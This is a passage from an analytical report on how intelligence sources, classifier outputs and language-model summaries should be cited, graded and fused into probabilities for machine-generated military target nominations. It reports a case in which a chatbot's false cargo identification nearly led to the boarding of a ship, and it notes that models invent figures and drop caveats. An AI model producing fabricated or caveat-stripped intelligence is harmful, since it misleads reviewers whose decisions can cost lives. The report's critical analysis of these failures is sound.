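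Samet suggested keeping a separate record of each source's reliability, possibly with different ratings for different types of information. R1's informant could then have different letters for different subjects. A service could keep such a record and still use the Admiralty code.

In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue that rigid, all-purpose evaluation methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", and they propose flexible guidelines that take account of context. A fixed 81% would hide the officer's judgement more than the B2 does, since a reviewer could no longer see that a person had chosen between a 2 and a 3. But flexible guidelines alone would not give a fusion program values to calculate with.

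A workable compromise would be to store the original grade with the value the software used and a note of where that value came from, then repeat the calculation with higher and lower values. For R1 the programmer could try 53% and 90%, the lowest and highest values the captains gave a 2. If Building 14 stays on the list at 90% but drops off at 53%, the nomination depends on how someone interpreted the 2.

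## Citing each source under ICD 206

A reviewer who sees a grade of B2 beside a value of 81% has to find R1 to check either one. The grade doesn't show which report it belongs to, who issued the report or where to find it. US intelligence analysts record those details under ICD 206, a directive for finished intelligence products that predates today's targeting software.

### From Iraq's weapons to the 2015 text

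Before the 2003 invasion, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came largely from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and US analysts could not question. He later admitted inventing the story. Readers of the finished assessments had little chance of seeing how much depended on him.

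Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after this failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the US agencies and required reviews of whether their products properly describe the quality and reliability of their sources. The first ICD 206, issued on 17 October 2007, required analysts to give structured sourcing for all significant reporting behind their judgements, so that readers could understand its "quantity and quality", as the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* reported.

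The director's office, ODNI, replaced that version in January 2015 with *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a running list of the published texts, includes no later edition. The 2015 text names the 2004 act as one of its legal bases and does not mention Iraq. Under its rules, readers would have seen that the claims about mobile laboratories depended on Curveball, but not that he was lying.

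### What an analyst has to cite

ODNI says a source can be a person, a document, a passage, a database or a single data record. Analysts must add a source reference citation when their text names a source directly ("according to ...") or when a specific part of the analysis depends on one, such as a judgement, an estimate, an alternative hypothesis or a level of confidence. The citation is an endnote, and a superscript number links it to the passage it supports. In the Building 14 example, an analyst would cite R4 for the statement that military vehicles are present, but not for the statement that the building is a command post.

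The endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a form analysts can use. If a weekly summary repeats R1, the analyst cites R1. For R5, the analyst should cite the survey or report that led someone to enter "military" in the database, if that document still exists, rather than the database entry. For R2, the analyst can cite only the partner service's report, because the partner doesn't name its source. Citing original sources can reveal that two reports share an origin only if someone can trace both back to it, which isn't possible for R2.

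Analysts must also explain why a source is relevant if a reader who opened it would not see why, for instance because it makes sense only alongside another source. R3, a radio intercept, needs such an explanation because a reader has to know about R1 to see why it is in the file.

Each endnote also needs a source descriptor, unless the analyst has put it in the main text, as ODNI prefers. The descriptor can cover the source's access, motives, bias or expertise, possible deception, or the technical details of collection. Analysts also use it to note when the information is much older than the publication. Without that note, the endnote gives only the date of issue, so an entry that nobody has checked for seven years could carry last week's date if the database was reissued then.

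When citing an intelligence report, analysts must take the source descriptor from the report itself, and must mark and explain any substantial change. Software developers should follow the same rule, especially if they use language models to summarise files. A model might shorten "usually reliable, access to the building unclear" to "usually reliable", which removes the caveat that a reviewer of Building 14 most needs. A program can compare the two versions and flag the missing words.

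ICD 206 has no element for an Admiralty grade. An analyst could write "B2" into the descriptor, but a fusion program that reads only structured fields would probably miss it. The evidence record therefore needs a separate field for the grade.

### The clinic listing and the summary statement

Appended reference citations are optional. They cover background and further reading that did not expressly affect the analysis, and they come after the main endnotes. Each has a classification marking, enough detail for readers with access to find the material, and a brief reason for including it.

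R6 is the public listing of a clinic, but a nomination can satisfy every citation rule without mentioning the clinic. If an analyst had considered that Building 14 might be a clinic, that alternative would depend on R6, and R6 would need a full citation. The agency would then have to keep a record of the web page for at least a year, since such pages change. If the analyst had seen the listing and set it aside, it could perhaps be included as an appended reference. But the fusion software never used R6, and ODNI does not let analysts add appended references just to show how widely they searched.

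The best chance of catching the omission is the source summary statement. It should describe the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, identify those that matter most to the main judgements, and explain which ones corroborate or conflict with each other. It should also mention any specialist knowledge behind the assessment. For Building 14 an analyst who had searched public records could write:

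> The judgement that Building 14 is a command post depends mainly on R1, which came from a usually reliable informant whose access to the building is unclear. R2 is consistent with R1 but may come from the same informant. R3 and R4 indicate military activity at or near the building. R5 supports a military use, but nobody has checked it in seven years. R6, a public listing of a clinic at the address, conflicts with this account, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

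ODNI does not require these statements but strongly encourages them, especially as sources grow in number or complexity. They ought to be compulsory for target nominations, because a reviewer with half a minute would learn more from one such statement than from five complete endnotes.

### Public data and AI tools

Web pages, commercial databases and the output of AI tools do not fit easily into endnotes designed for numbered reports. On 2 December 2024 ODNI signed a supplement, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), on publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. It replaced a 2017 standard that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The new standard is unclassified, so data companies and allied services can also follow it. In it, ODNI gives detailed instructions for describing a source, including whether the source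 is credible, and asks agencies to limit sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

Pangea Research describes the 2024 edition as the first with citation requirements for AI, including machine learning, computer vision and generative models. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, explained that the purpose is to let analysts cite the machine inferences, judgements or scores they use, and "how they were determined".

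Describing an AI tool in a citation takes more than its name. *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's online guide, has a checklist that includes the model version, the origin of the training data, and the tool's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that it finds). For generative AI, *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, from the software vendor Babel Street, gives a sample description with the platform and the full prompt.

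With details like these, the record for R4 would show which classifier produced the 0.91 and how often that classifier is wrong. It is less clear whether an analyst would have to supply them. ICS 206-01 covers public and commercial information, so it should apply if the image came from a commercial satellite company, but the case for applying it is weaker if the same classifier examined video from a military drone. ICD 206 directs agencies to refer new kinds of source to ODNI so that it can consider further guidance. A developer can include these details without waiting for that guidance, because an error rate is equally useful to a reviewer whether the imagery is commercial or military.

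### Whether a machine nomination counts as a product

ICD 206 applies only to products that an intelligence agency's analytic component creates, that the agency reviews or validates, and that go to readers outside the agency. The agency must also have designated that type of product, in consultation with ODNI, for a central list.

A nomination that exists only as a database row or a symbol on a map could qualify as a product, because ODNI counts databases, graphics and interactive publications as products. The other conditions are harder to meet. If targeting staff at a combatant command generate a nomination and use it themselves, no intelligence agency has created it and sent it out. If it goes straight from the software to an operator's screen, no agency has reviewed it either. A nomination would come much closer if analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specialises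 in imagery and maps, checked it and sent it to a command. It would still have to be on the list, and no public source shows that any agency has listed machine target nominations.

ICD 206 on its own therefore probably doesn't cover most machine nominations. This is perverse, because the duty to cite sources is weaker for unreviewed nominations, which need them more than reviewed ones do. Agencies can also ask ODNI to exempt a whole type of product from particular provisions if they expect mission-critical circumstances to consistently prevent compliance. A fast targeting feed would be an obvious candidate for such an exemption.

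An agency can issue a product covered by the directive without source citations if including them would delay it too much. ODNI gives crises and time-sensitive or unit-level military operations as examples. The agency must then reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as it can, and within 30 days.

Allowing 30 days to supply a citation is a sensible compromise for a warning or an assessment, because readers can revise their opinion when the sources arrive, but it suits target nominations badly. At the average rate of the Iran campaign, US forces would strike about 10,000 targets in that time. Investigators would still benefit from the late sources, but reviewers would have had to decide without them.

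Software also weakens the reason for the delay. An analyst in a crisis may have no time to type endnotes, but a program that has read R1 already has its serial number, issuer and date, and can attach them at once. Only the summary statement and any new descriptor take human effort and so justify extra time, and they should still be attached before anyone approves the strike.

### What a target folder must cite

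The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (CJCSI 3370.01B, 2016) requires targeteers to document their sources in accordance with ICD 206 before a candidate target goes to vetting, whether or not ODNI would call the target folder an analytic product. The instruction binds the Defense Department but not the CIA's own lethal operations, as Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* pointed out.

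Sourcing is one of the nine elements that intelligence agencies examine during vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it especially important in coalition operations, because disclosure officers need it to decide what allies may see. But targeteers can skip this stage of development for military units, personnel and equipment with a plainly military function, and forces in a crisis may attack targets that nobody has developed to the standard. Building 14 is not plainly military, so its folder would need sources in a planned campaign.

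The sample folders in the instruction record much less about sources than ICD 206 calls for. In the samples for a radio relay station, a terrorist leader and a shipping company, the source entry gives only a report's serial number, originator and date. A reviewer could retrieve the report with those details, but the entry has no descriptor or page number. It is also separate from the statements in the folder, so the reviewer can't tell which of them the report supports. The samples may be abbreviated, but busy staff tend to copy the samples they are given.

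The confidence level on each remark in the military's target database could mislead a reviewer. Analysts must select it by hand, and if they forget, the database enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged", which is also the label of an Admiralty 6. A later reader can't tell whether an analyst chose that rating or skipped the field, and a fusion program would treat both cases the same way. A field that no analyst has filled in should stay visibly blank.

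The instruction goes further than ICD 206 in one respect. When material has no report number and does not fit in the database, such as drone video and tactical reports from field units, targeteers must put it in the folder itself so that the record holds all the intelligence they used. For Building 14, the folder would have to include the image behind R4 as well as the classifier's score.

### The fields for one evidence item

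The two sets of rules convert easily into a form, which the table shows filled in for R1 with invented details. The form includes all nine elements of an ICD 206 endnote, with the three classification markings in one row, and adds what fusion requires.

| Field | Basis | Entry for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | Endnote number in ICD 206 | Building 14 is a military command post |
| Originator | ICD 206, target folder | The agency that runs the informant |
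| Identifier | ICD 206, target folder | HR-0417 |
| Title | ICD 206 | "Military use of Building 14" |
| Date of issue | ICD 206, target folder | 4 May 2026 |
| Page or paragraph | ICD 206 | Paragraph 3 |
| Classification | ICD 206 | Citation: Confidential. Extract: Secret. Whole report: Secret |
| Source descriptor | ICD 206 | Informant has reported before and has usually been right. Access to the inside of the building unclear |
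| Changes to descriptor | ICD 206 | None |
| Date of information | Descriptor in ICD 206 | 20 April 2026 |
| Grade | Admiralty code | B2 under STANAG 2511, after comparison with R3 and R5 |
| Value used in fusion | Added for software | Blank until the software runs |

Software can copy most of these entries from the report's header, but not the claim. A report like R1 may contain several statements, about convoys as well as command posts, and somebody has to decide which one the nomination uses. A language model could propose the match, but an officer should confirm it, because a wrong entry would attach a genuine report and its grade to something the informant never said.

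The form needs small changes for other items. R4 has no page, so the record would give the image number and the position of the vehicles in the frame. R2's originator is the partner's country, as ODNI asks when a foreign service supplies a report. The descriptor has to state that R2's original source is unknown.

### Citing thousands of items

Twelve fields for each of five items come to 60 entries for Building 14. A system that produced 340 nominations of this size a day, matching the rate of strikes in Iran, would generate about 20,000 entries a day. Computers can store that easily, but people have to read some of it, and many nominations will draw on far more than five items. One hour of drone video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, and a classifier may report a vehicle in any of them. Each detection could count as a source under ODNI's definition.

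ODNI tells analysts to give readers enough information to assess and retrieve the sources, "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, a 2017 ODNI directive, repeats this phrase and explains that shorter listings speed up decisions about re-use. An officer may have to clear each extra classified source before an ally can see the product. Long lists can also mislead, because forty endnotes look like strong support even if 39 of them come from the same camera.

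The system can follow this advice and still meet the Joint Chiefs' demand that the folder hold all the intelligence used, by storing everything but citing selectively. For the drone video, a single citation could give the start and end times, the classifier's version, the number of frames it examined and the number in which it found a vehicle, with a link to all the frames. Citing only the frame that scored 0.91 would be shorter, but it would hide any frames in which the classifier found no vehicle.

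Choosing what to cite is harder when the items differ. A program could apply ODNI's criterion, that part of the analysis depends on the source, by removing one item, repeating the fusion, and citing the item if Building 14 dropped off the list or fell well down it. This test fails when items duplicate each other. If either R1 or R2 is removed, the other still supports the claim that the building is a command post, so the program might cite neither. It would have to remove both together, which it can do only if someone has recorded that they may share an origin.

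The test also does not cover items the software never used, such as R6. A designer would need a separate rule requiring a citation for any known item that conflicts with the nomination, however little weight the software gave it.

In 2015 ODNI also planned a technical remedy, a system that would check a reader's credentials and open the cited material directly. Such links would keep the visible list short for reviewers with the right clearance. Somebody would still have to set a cutoff for listing items on the page rather than behind the link. The record should state that cutoff and how many items fall below it, so that a reviewer who sees five citations knows whether the software used five items or 5,000.

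## Grading sensors, classifiers and language models as sources

A full citation for R4 identifies the classifier that detected military vehicles at Building 14 and the version that was running, but the reviewer still has to decide how far to trust it. An enemy can fool a classifier with decoys or camouflage, but unlike an informant, it has no motive to lie, so its reliability depends on how often it is right. Testers can measure that far more precisely than any officer can for R1's informant.

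### Hit rates and false alarms

Testers run a classifier on images whose contents they already know. The hit rate is the share of images with vehicles in which the classifier reports vehicles. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without vehicles in which it reports them. Testers need both rates because a classifier that reported vehicles in every image would have a perfect hit rate but be useless. They can test the radio receiver behind R3 the same way, by switching transmitters on and off at known positions and counting the correct and false reports.

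Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is a less stable measure because it depends on how common the targets are. If a classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 90% of its detections are correct when half the images show vehicles, but only about 16% are correct when one image in 50 does. The practitioner's guide to ICS 206-01 asks for precision and recall (another name for the hit rate). A fusion program can't work out the false-alarm rate from these two figures alone, so a record that follows the guide should also state how many of the test images contained vehicles.

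### What a score of 0.91 means

An image classifier gives each possible label a score, here between 0 and 1. During training, developers adjust the program until images of vehicles tend to score high for "vehicle" and other images tend to score low. This doesn't guarantee that 91% of the detections scoring 0.91 are correct. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match the observed frequencies in this way.

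Testers can check calibration by collecting 100 detections with scores close to 0.91 and counting the correct ones. If only 70 are correct, the classifier is overconfident at that level, and developers can make the program report 0.70 instead. But the correction holds only for images like those in the test. It will fail in a region where vehicles are much rarer, because a larger share of the detections there will be false.

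A classifier's score is its own output, so it can't serve as an independent grade. *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits* (Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues, 2024) notes that human experts may be able to estimate the credibility of their own information, but automated sources need outside evaluation.

Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.91 would be the probability that the image shows military vehicles, not the probability that Building 14 is a command post.

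### The likelihood ratio of R4

A likelihood ratio connects the detection to the claim about the building. It is the number of times more probable an evidence item is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose testers ran the classifier on images of 100 known command posts and 100 other buildings. It reported military vehicles at 60 of the command posts and 20 of the other buildings. For the claim "this is a command post", R4 then has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20:

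0.60 / 0.20 = 3

A detection is three times as likely at a command post as at another building. If the odds were even beforehand, R4 alone would raise the probability of a command post to 75%. A program that mistook the score for this probability would use 91%, or odds of about ten to one, and so treat R4 as more than three times as strong as it is.

The ratio is low partly because the classifier makes mistakes and partly because vehicles are a weak sign of a command post. To separate the two, suppose that military vehicles stand outside five in seven command posts and one in seven other buildings. The table shows how the ratio would change with the conditions, and its second row gives the ratio of 3. All the figures are invented.

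| Conditions | Vehicles present and reported | Vehicles absent but reported | Likelihood ratio for "command post" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Clear weather, familiar terrain | 80% | 10% | 3 |
| Haze | 40% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Camouflage, unfamiliar terrain | 40% | 30% | 1.2 |

A perfect classifier would raise the ratio only to 5, because some other buildings also have military vehicles outside. In the worst conditions, a detection provides almost no evidence, yet the classifier could still score it 0.91. A single letter grade for this classifier would have to cover every row.

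The choice of "other buildings" matters as much as the weather. If the testers chose mostly houses and shops, the 0.20 may not hold for barracks or depots, where military vehicles are common. R4 is therefore better at distinguishing a command post from a house than from another military building.

The size of the test matters too. Six detections at ten command posts and two at ten other buildings would also give a ratio of 3, but one more false alarm would reduce it to 2. A service may struggle to find even ten enemy command posts whose function it knows for certain, so the record should give the counts as well as the rates.

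In the same test, the classifier missed 40% of the command posts and correctly reported no vehicles at 80% of the other buildings. An image without a detection therefore has a ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds that the building is a command post. Software that saves only detections discards this evidence.

With enough test images, the service could also use the score by calculating a separate ratio for detections that score above 0.90. That ratio might be higher than 3. Without that test, the program should use 3.

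### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The public figures for Maven's accuracy are old and leave out false alarms. About a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits the news site Defense One. The trials probably date from December 2017, when Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). In later tests, which became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

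The drop from 80% to 60% doesn't prove that Maven got worse, because the tests may have used different objects and images. Neither figure is enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. If the 60% is a hit rate, a detection would be strong evidence if the false-alarm rate were 1%, but worthless if it were 60%.

Terrain seems to have been a lasting problem. Shabibi reports that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. By 2024 the training data still leaned towards deserts, and the success rate was lower elsewhere. In May 2026, introducing an interview with Manson, GZERO Media (2026) still listed algorithms' failure outside their training environment as one of the technology's limits.

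Newer reporting covers speed better than accuracy. Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. GZERO Media reports that the ability to cross-check is eroding. The current image models may well be much better than those of 2017 or 2024, but a reviewer needs the error rates of the version that produced R4. Outsiders can't estimate those rates from results in the field, because the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms supported in Iraq and Syria is classified. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That is a reason to doubt claims of greater accuracy, but civilian harm can't be used as an error rate because it also depends on how many strikes commanders order and under what rules.

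### When a language model is a source

Language models translate and summarise many of the reports that reach a fusion program, and extract claims such as "Building 14 is a command post". A model that summarises R1 has no access to the building and adds no evidence about it. The informant is still the source, so R1 should keep its B2 grade, and the summary is a processing step. If the program gave the model its own letter, R1 and its summary could look like two reports.

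A processing step can still introduce errors. Suppose R2 arrived in another language and used a word that can mean either "headquarters" or "head office". If a model translated it as "command post", that choice would settle the most important question in the file, and a reviewer couldn't discover the other meaning from the translation. The record therefore has to include the original text.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US intelligence analyst, sets out what analysts need from a generative tool to meet ICD 203. The tool must cite the original documents so that analysts can check and recreate its findings, mark exact quotations, and separate facts from characterisations. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team that sees a driver go through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. If the tool reports only that the subject drove "evasively",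 it replaces what the team saw with an interpretation.

A model that draws a conclusion found in none of its documents is doing an analyst's work. This happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of CNN's anonymous sources called the report "entirely false".

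*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a blog's retelling of the CNN story, adds that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence product. If that is right, the second use caused much of the harm, because officers are used to trusting that format. A record tying each claim to a source passage would probably have exposed the problem early, since no passage would have mentioned nuclear components.

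A model can also answer from its training, without any document. It is then itself the source, and a poor one, because nobody can trace where the answer came from. If it invents a figure, that figure looks the same in a database as a measured one. Engineers at the Chinese institute that designed the J-20 fighter warned in June 2026 that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), a blog post based on a newspaper report.

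| What the model did | Role | What the record should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Translated a report | Processing step | Original text, translation, model version, words with more than one meaning |
| Summarised a report | Processing step | Full report, summary, instructions, model version |
| Extracted a claim | Processing step | Exact passage, extracted claim, model version, name of the officer who confirmed the match |
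| Drew a conclusion from several reports | Judgement | All inputs, instructions, output, model version, name of the responsible analyst |
| Answered from its training | Source, graded F | Question, answer, model version |

The record should keep the output itself, because the same model can give a different answer to the same instructions the next day.

At Maven's reported speed of 5,000 targets a day, officers could not confirm every extraction. If each target had five items, as Building 14 does, models would handle 25,000 items a day. Officers could instead check a random sample. Four errors in 200 extractions would suggest an error rate of 2%, or roughly 500 errors a day, and the record could show that rate beside each unchecked item. Officers would still have to personally check any extraction that a nomination depends on, because an average error rate doesn't show whether a particular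 extraction is wrong.

### Labels for machine-made products

US intelligence agencies have had a rule on labelling since January 2025, when ODNI signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505). ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive's amended text, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.

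The label has to go on each item. A watermark on the whole nomination would be of little use, because every machine nomination would carry one. With item labels, a reviewer of Building 14 would see that a classifier produced R4, that an informant supplied R1, and whether a model had summarised R1.

Other parts of ICD 505 are more useful for the evidence record. Agencies must list their models in a central registry, so the version number in a citation can refer to an entry there. They must keep AI outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and where relevant they must design AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. They must also test for unexpected shifts in performance, continuously or at intervals they choose. If a planned change to a model could seriously harm another agency's work, they must give at least 30 days' notice.

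The directive applies to intelligence agencies, so it probably doesn't bind targeting staff at a combatant command who run their own software. It also almost entirely exempts free public AI tools that staff use lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could therefore use a free chatbot to draft part of a product from public information without triggering the labelling rule. The record should still identify the model, because a free chatbot can misread a web page as easily as an official system.

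### Letters or error rates

NATO already extends its reliability letters to machines, and evaluators base a sensor's letter on its known accuracy. Using the same scale is practical because reviewers already know it and one format covers both informants and cameras. An officer who learns that a camera has a damaged lens can lower its letter without waiting for a new test. If nobody has tested a classifier in the conditions of the image, the officer can give it an F, which means its reliability cannot be judged.

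No public rule sets the error rates for a B, and a single letter can't show both a miss rate and a false alarm rate. Suppose one classifier misses half the vehicles but never raises a false alarm, while another finds every vehicle but raises a false alarm in half the empty images. An officer might reasonably give both a C. Yet a detection by the first proves that vehicles are present, while a detection by the second has a likelihood ratio of only 2. A finding of no vehicles is conclusive only if it comes from the second.

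Reliability letters also reflect past performance. An informant's reliability can change, but rarely as abruptly as a classifier's, which an update can change overnight. If version 3 earned a B over two years, that grade is weak evidence of version 4's reliability.

Sidheekh and colleagues offer a measure that the fusion program can calculate for each case. They train a separate predictor for each type of input and then combine the predictions. To find the credibility of input j, the program compares the combined result with and without it:

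Cⱼ = δ(P(Y | all predictions) ‖ P(Y | all predictions except j))

Here Y is the answer the program searches for, and δ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Dividing each value by the total gives scores that add up to 1. A reviewer could quickly see whether R4 accounted for most of the difference.

The name "credibility" is misleading, though, because an input can change the result greatly and still be wrong. R1 and R2 could also both score low only because each repeats the other. The removal test for citations has the same weakness. Sidheekh and colleagues argue that noise lowers an input's score, but their theorem sets only a minimum for the expected score, so it doesn't guarantee that a noisier input ranks lower. The measure is better understood as influence, and a record could label it that way.

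The main entry for a machine should be its measured error rates. The record can also give a letter grade as a summary, but the letter should cover only one version of the machine in stated conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's principles for explainable AI, which McMahon wants agencies to adopt, support the limit on conditions, because under them a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for. If an image falls outside the tested conditions, the record should show F and leave the error rates blank.

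For R4, the entry could read:

> Version 4 of the image classifier detected military vehicles at Building 14 with a score of 0.91, which is not a probability. In tests in clear weather and familiar terrain, this version reported military vehicles at 60 of 100 command posts and 20 of 100 other buildings, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 for "command post". The image of Building 14 was taken in the same conditions. This version has not been tested with decoys or camouflage.

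The last sentence matters most if the enemy knows the classifier is in use. A few wooden trucks outside an empty building could produce a high-scoring detection, and the 20 false alarms in the test would not show how often that happens.

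## Combining graded reports into one probability

R4 has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim that Building 14 is a command post. R1, R2 and R3 have Admiralty grades, and R5, the database entry, has neither. A fusion program can't directly combine a 3, a B2 and the word "military", so somebody has to put all five items on one scale first.

### Turning grades into numbers

Specialists who exchange warnings about computer attacks already have a conversion table. Their data format, STIX, allows a confidence value from 0 to 100. An appendix to *STIX v2.1* (2025), the specification maintained by the standards body OASIS, converts the Admiralty numbers into such values. For comparison, the last column below shows the average probabilities that Samet's captains gave.

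| Credibility | STIX value | Range that converts back to this number | Captains' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, confirmed by other sources | 90 | 80–100 | 93% |
| 2, probably true | 70 | 60–79 | 79% |
| 3, possibly true | 50 | 40–59 | 61% |
| 4, doubtful | 30 | 20–39 | 38% |
| 5, improbable | 10 | 0–19 | 21% |
| 6, truth cannot be judged | None | None | Not asked |

OASIS has no table for converting the reliability letter to a number, so R1's B2 and R2's F2 both become 70, and the difference between a known informant and an unknown source is lost before fusion begins. A 6 gets no value, so it looks like a missing grade. The military's target database creates the same confusion in reverse. On OASIS's mailing list, a drafter had left open whether a 6 should be undefined or 0. Zero would have been worse, because another scale in the same appendix uses 0 for "impossible".

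The captains' averages are higher than the STIX values at every level, by as much as 11 points for a 3 or a 5. Neither set of numbers measures how often reports proved true, and the words on the scale don't have fixed probabilities either. Icard cites one study in which 90% of participants agreed that "probably" meant 75%, and another in which "probable" averaged 51%, with answers from 10% to 99%. The drafter on the mailing list was aligning the Admiralty code with several other scales and admitted to "minor artistic license" in choosing values that fitted together.

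A convention can still be useful if everyone follows it. In a 2017 proposal for the confidence field, Kelley, an analyst at the Center for Internet Security, required anyone using another scale to apply the conversions. But converting between scales can change a grade. A participant on OASIS's list worried that one program's "high" would appear in another as an Admiralty 1, "confirmed by other sources", even though nobody had confirmed the information.

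Under the published tables, R1's 2 becomes 70, and a program that uses only low, medium and high displays 70 as "high". If that program sends the report on, "high" becomes 85, which converts back to an Admiralty 1. R1 has then gone from "probably true" to "confirmed by other sources" without any new evidence. A 4 can become a 3 in the same way. Storing the original grade beside the number would prevent both errors.

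Dave Cridland, another participant, objected in 2016 that the Admiralty code could not be mapped to a single confidence score. Keirstead (2016) replied that STIX data would need other measures, such as credibility and relevance, but that the group should probably tackle one at a time. That was reasonable for a general file format, but a targeting record needs the missing letter to distinguish R1 from R2.

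A 70 is also hard to use in fusion because it records the officer's belief after comparing the report with everything else on file, not how much evidence the report adds. A report that raises a probability from 10% to 70% has a likelihood ratio of 21, while one that raises it from 50% to 70% has a ratio of 2.3. A program that always started from 50% would give R3, whose STIX value is 50, a ratio of 1 and so ignore the intercept. A grade can help somebody choose a likelihood ratio, but the ratio can't be read from a fixed table.

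### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each item on the odds:

odds after the item = odds before the item × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten buildings of this kind in the area is a command post. The prior odds, before any of the five items arrives, are then 1 to 9. The table lists the items in order of arrival, and their likelihood ratios are invented.

| Item | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
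|---|---|---|---|
| Before any item | | 1 to 9 | 0.100 |
| R5, database entry | 5 | 5 to 9 | 0.357 |
| R3, intercept | 2 | 10 to 9 | 0.526 |
| R1, informant | 4 | 40 to 9 | 0.816 |
| R2, partner service | 3 | 120 to 9 | 0.930 |
| R4, image detection | 3 | 360 to 9 | 0.976 |

The ratios multiply to 360, which gives final odds of 40 to 1 and a probability of 40/41, or 0.976. The order in which the reports arrive does not affect the result. R5, the oldest item, has the largest ratio.

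An analyst could work backwards from R1's grade, B2, to a ratio of 4. The officer who graded R1 already had R5 and R3 on file, so the probability was 0.526 before R1. If B2 means 81%, the captains' average, R1 must have raised the probability from 0.526 to 0.81, which takes a ratio of about 4. If B2 means 70%, the STIX value, the ratio is only about 2. The entry for R1 should therefore show which percentage for B2 produced the ratio of 4.

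The result also depends heavily on the prior. With the same five items, prior odds of 1 to 99 give a probability of 0.78, and prior odds of 1 to 999 give 0.26. A city with thousands of buildings and a few command posts might justify prior odds of 1 to 999. An endnote for each report would not explain the prior, so the evidence record needs a separate entry stating who chose it and why. If analysts chose prior odds of 1 to 9 because a database already listed Building 14 as military, they have counted R5 twice.

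Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent once we know whether Building 14 was a command post, so that seeing one item would not make any other more or less likely. R1 and R2 would fail this condition if they came from the same informant. The 0.976 is also only a first total, because it includes a seven-year-old entry at face value and leaves out the clinic listing.

Even if every input were right, one in 41 nominations with this probability would be wrong. At 340 such nominations a day, about eight would be wrong.

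### Leaving some belief unassigned

Bayesian updating divides all the probability between "command post" and "not a command post". Dempster-Shafer theory allows a third share for "unknown" and can combine evidence without a prior. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* applies the theory to sensors that help an operator identify a target.

Suppose R1 gives the claim support of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 unknown, and the analyst rates the informant's reliability at 0.75. These figures are close to the captains' averages for a 2 and a B, although the captains were answering a different question. Discounting multiplies the support by the reliability:

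0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6

The unknown share rises from 0.2 to 0.4. None of the lost support moves to "not a command post", because doubt about an informant is not evidence that the building is a clinic.

Now suppose that R3 gives the claim support of 0.5 and leaves 0.5 unknown. When both items support the same claim, only the product of their unknown shares remains unknown:

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The combined support is therefore 0.8. Neither item supports the opposite claim, so the theory leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned and gives a range of 0.8 to 1 for the claim's probability.

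Support of s for one claim, with the rest unknown, multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − s). R1's discounted support of 0.6 therefore acts like a likelihood ratio of 2.5, R3's 0.5 like a ratio of 2, and the combined 0.8 like a ratio of 5. From prior odds of 1 to 9, a ratio of 5 gives a probability of only 36%, so a reviewer who read 0.8 as an 80% probability would be badly overconfident. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* uses measure theory to describe how the Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods are related.

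The theory can distinguish evenly balanced evidence from complete ignorance, which a single probability cannot. It assigns 0.5 to each of two claims when the evidence is evenly balanced, and 1.0 to "unknown" when there is no evidence. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* uses a related theory so that operators can see ignorance as well as uncertainty.

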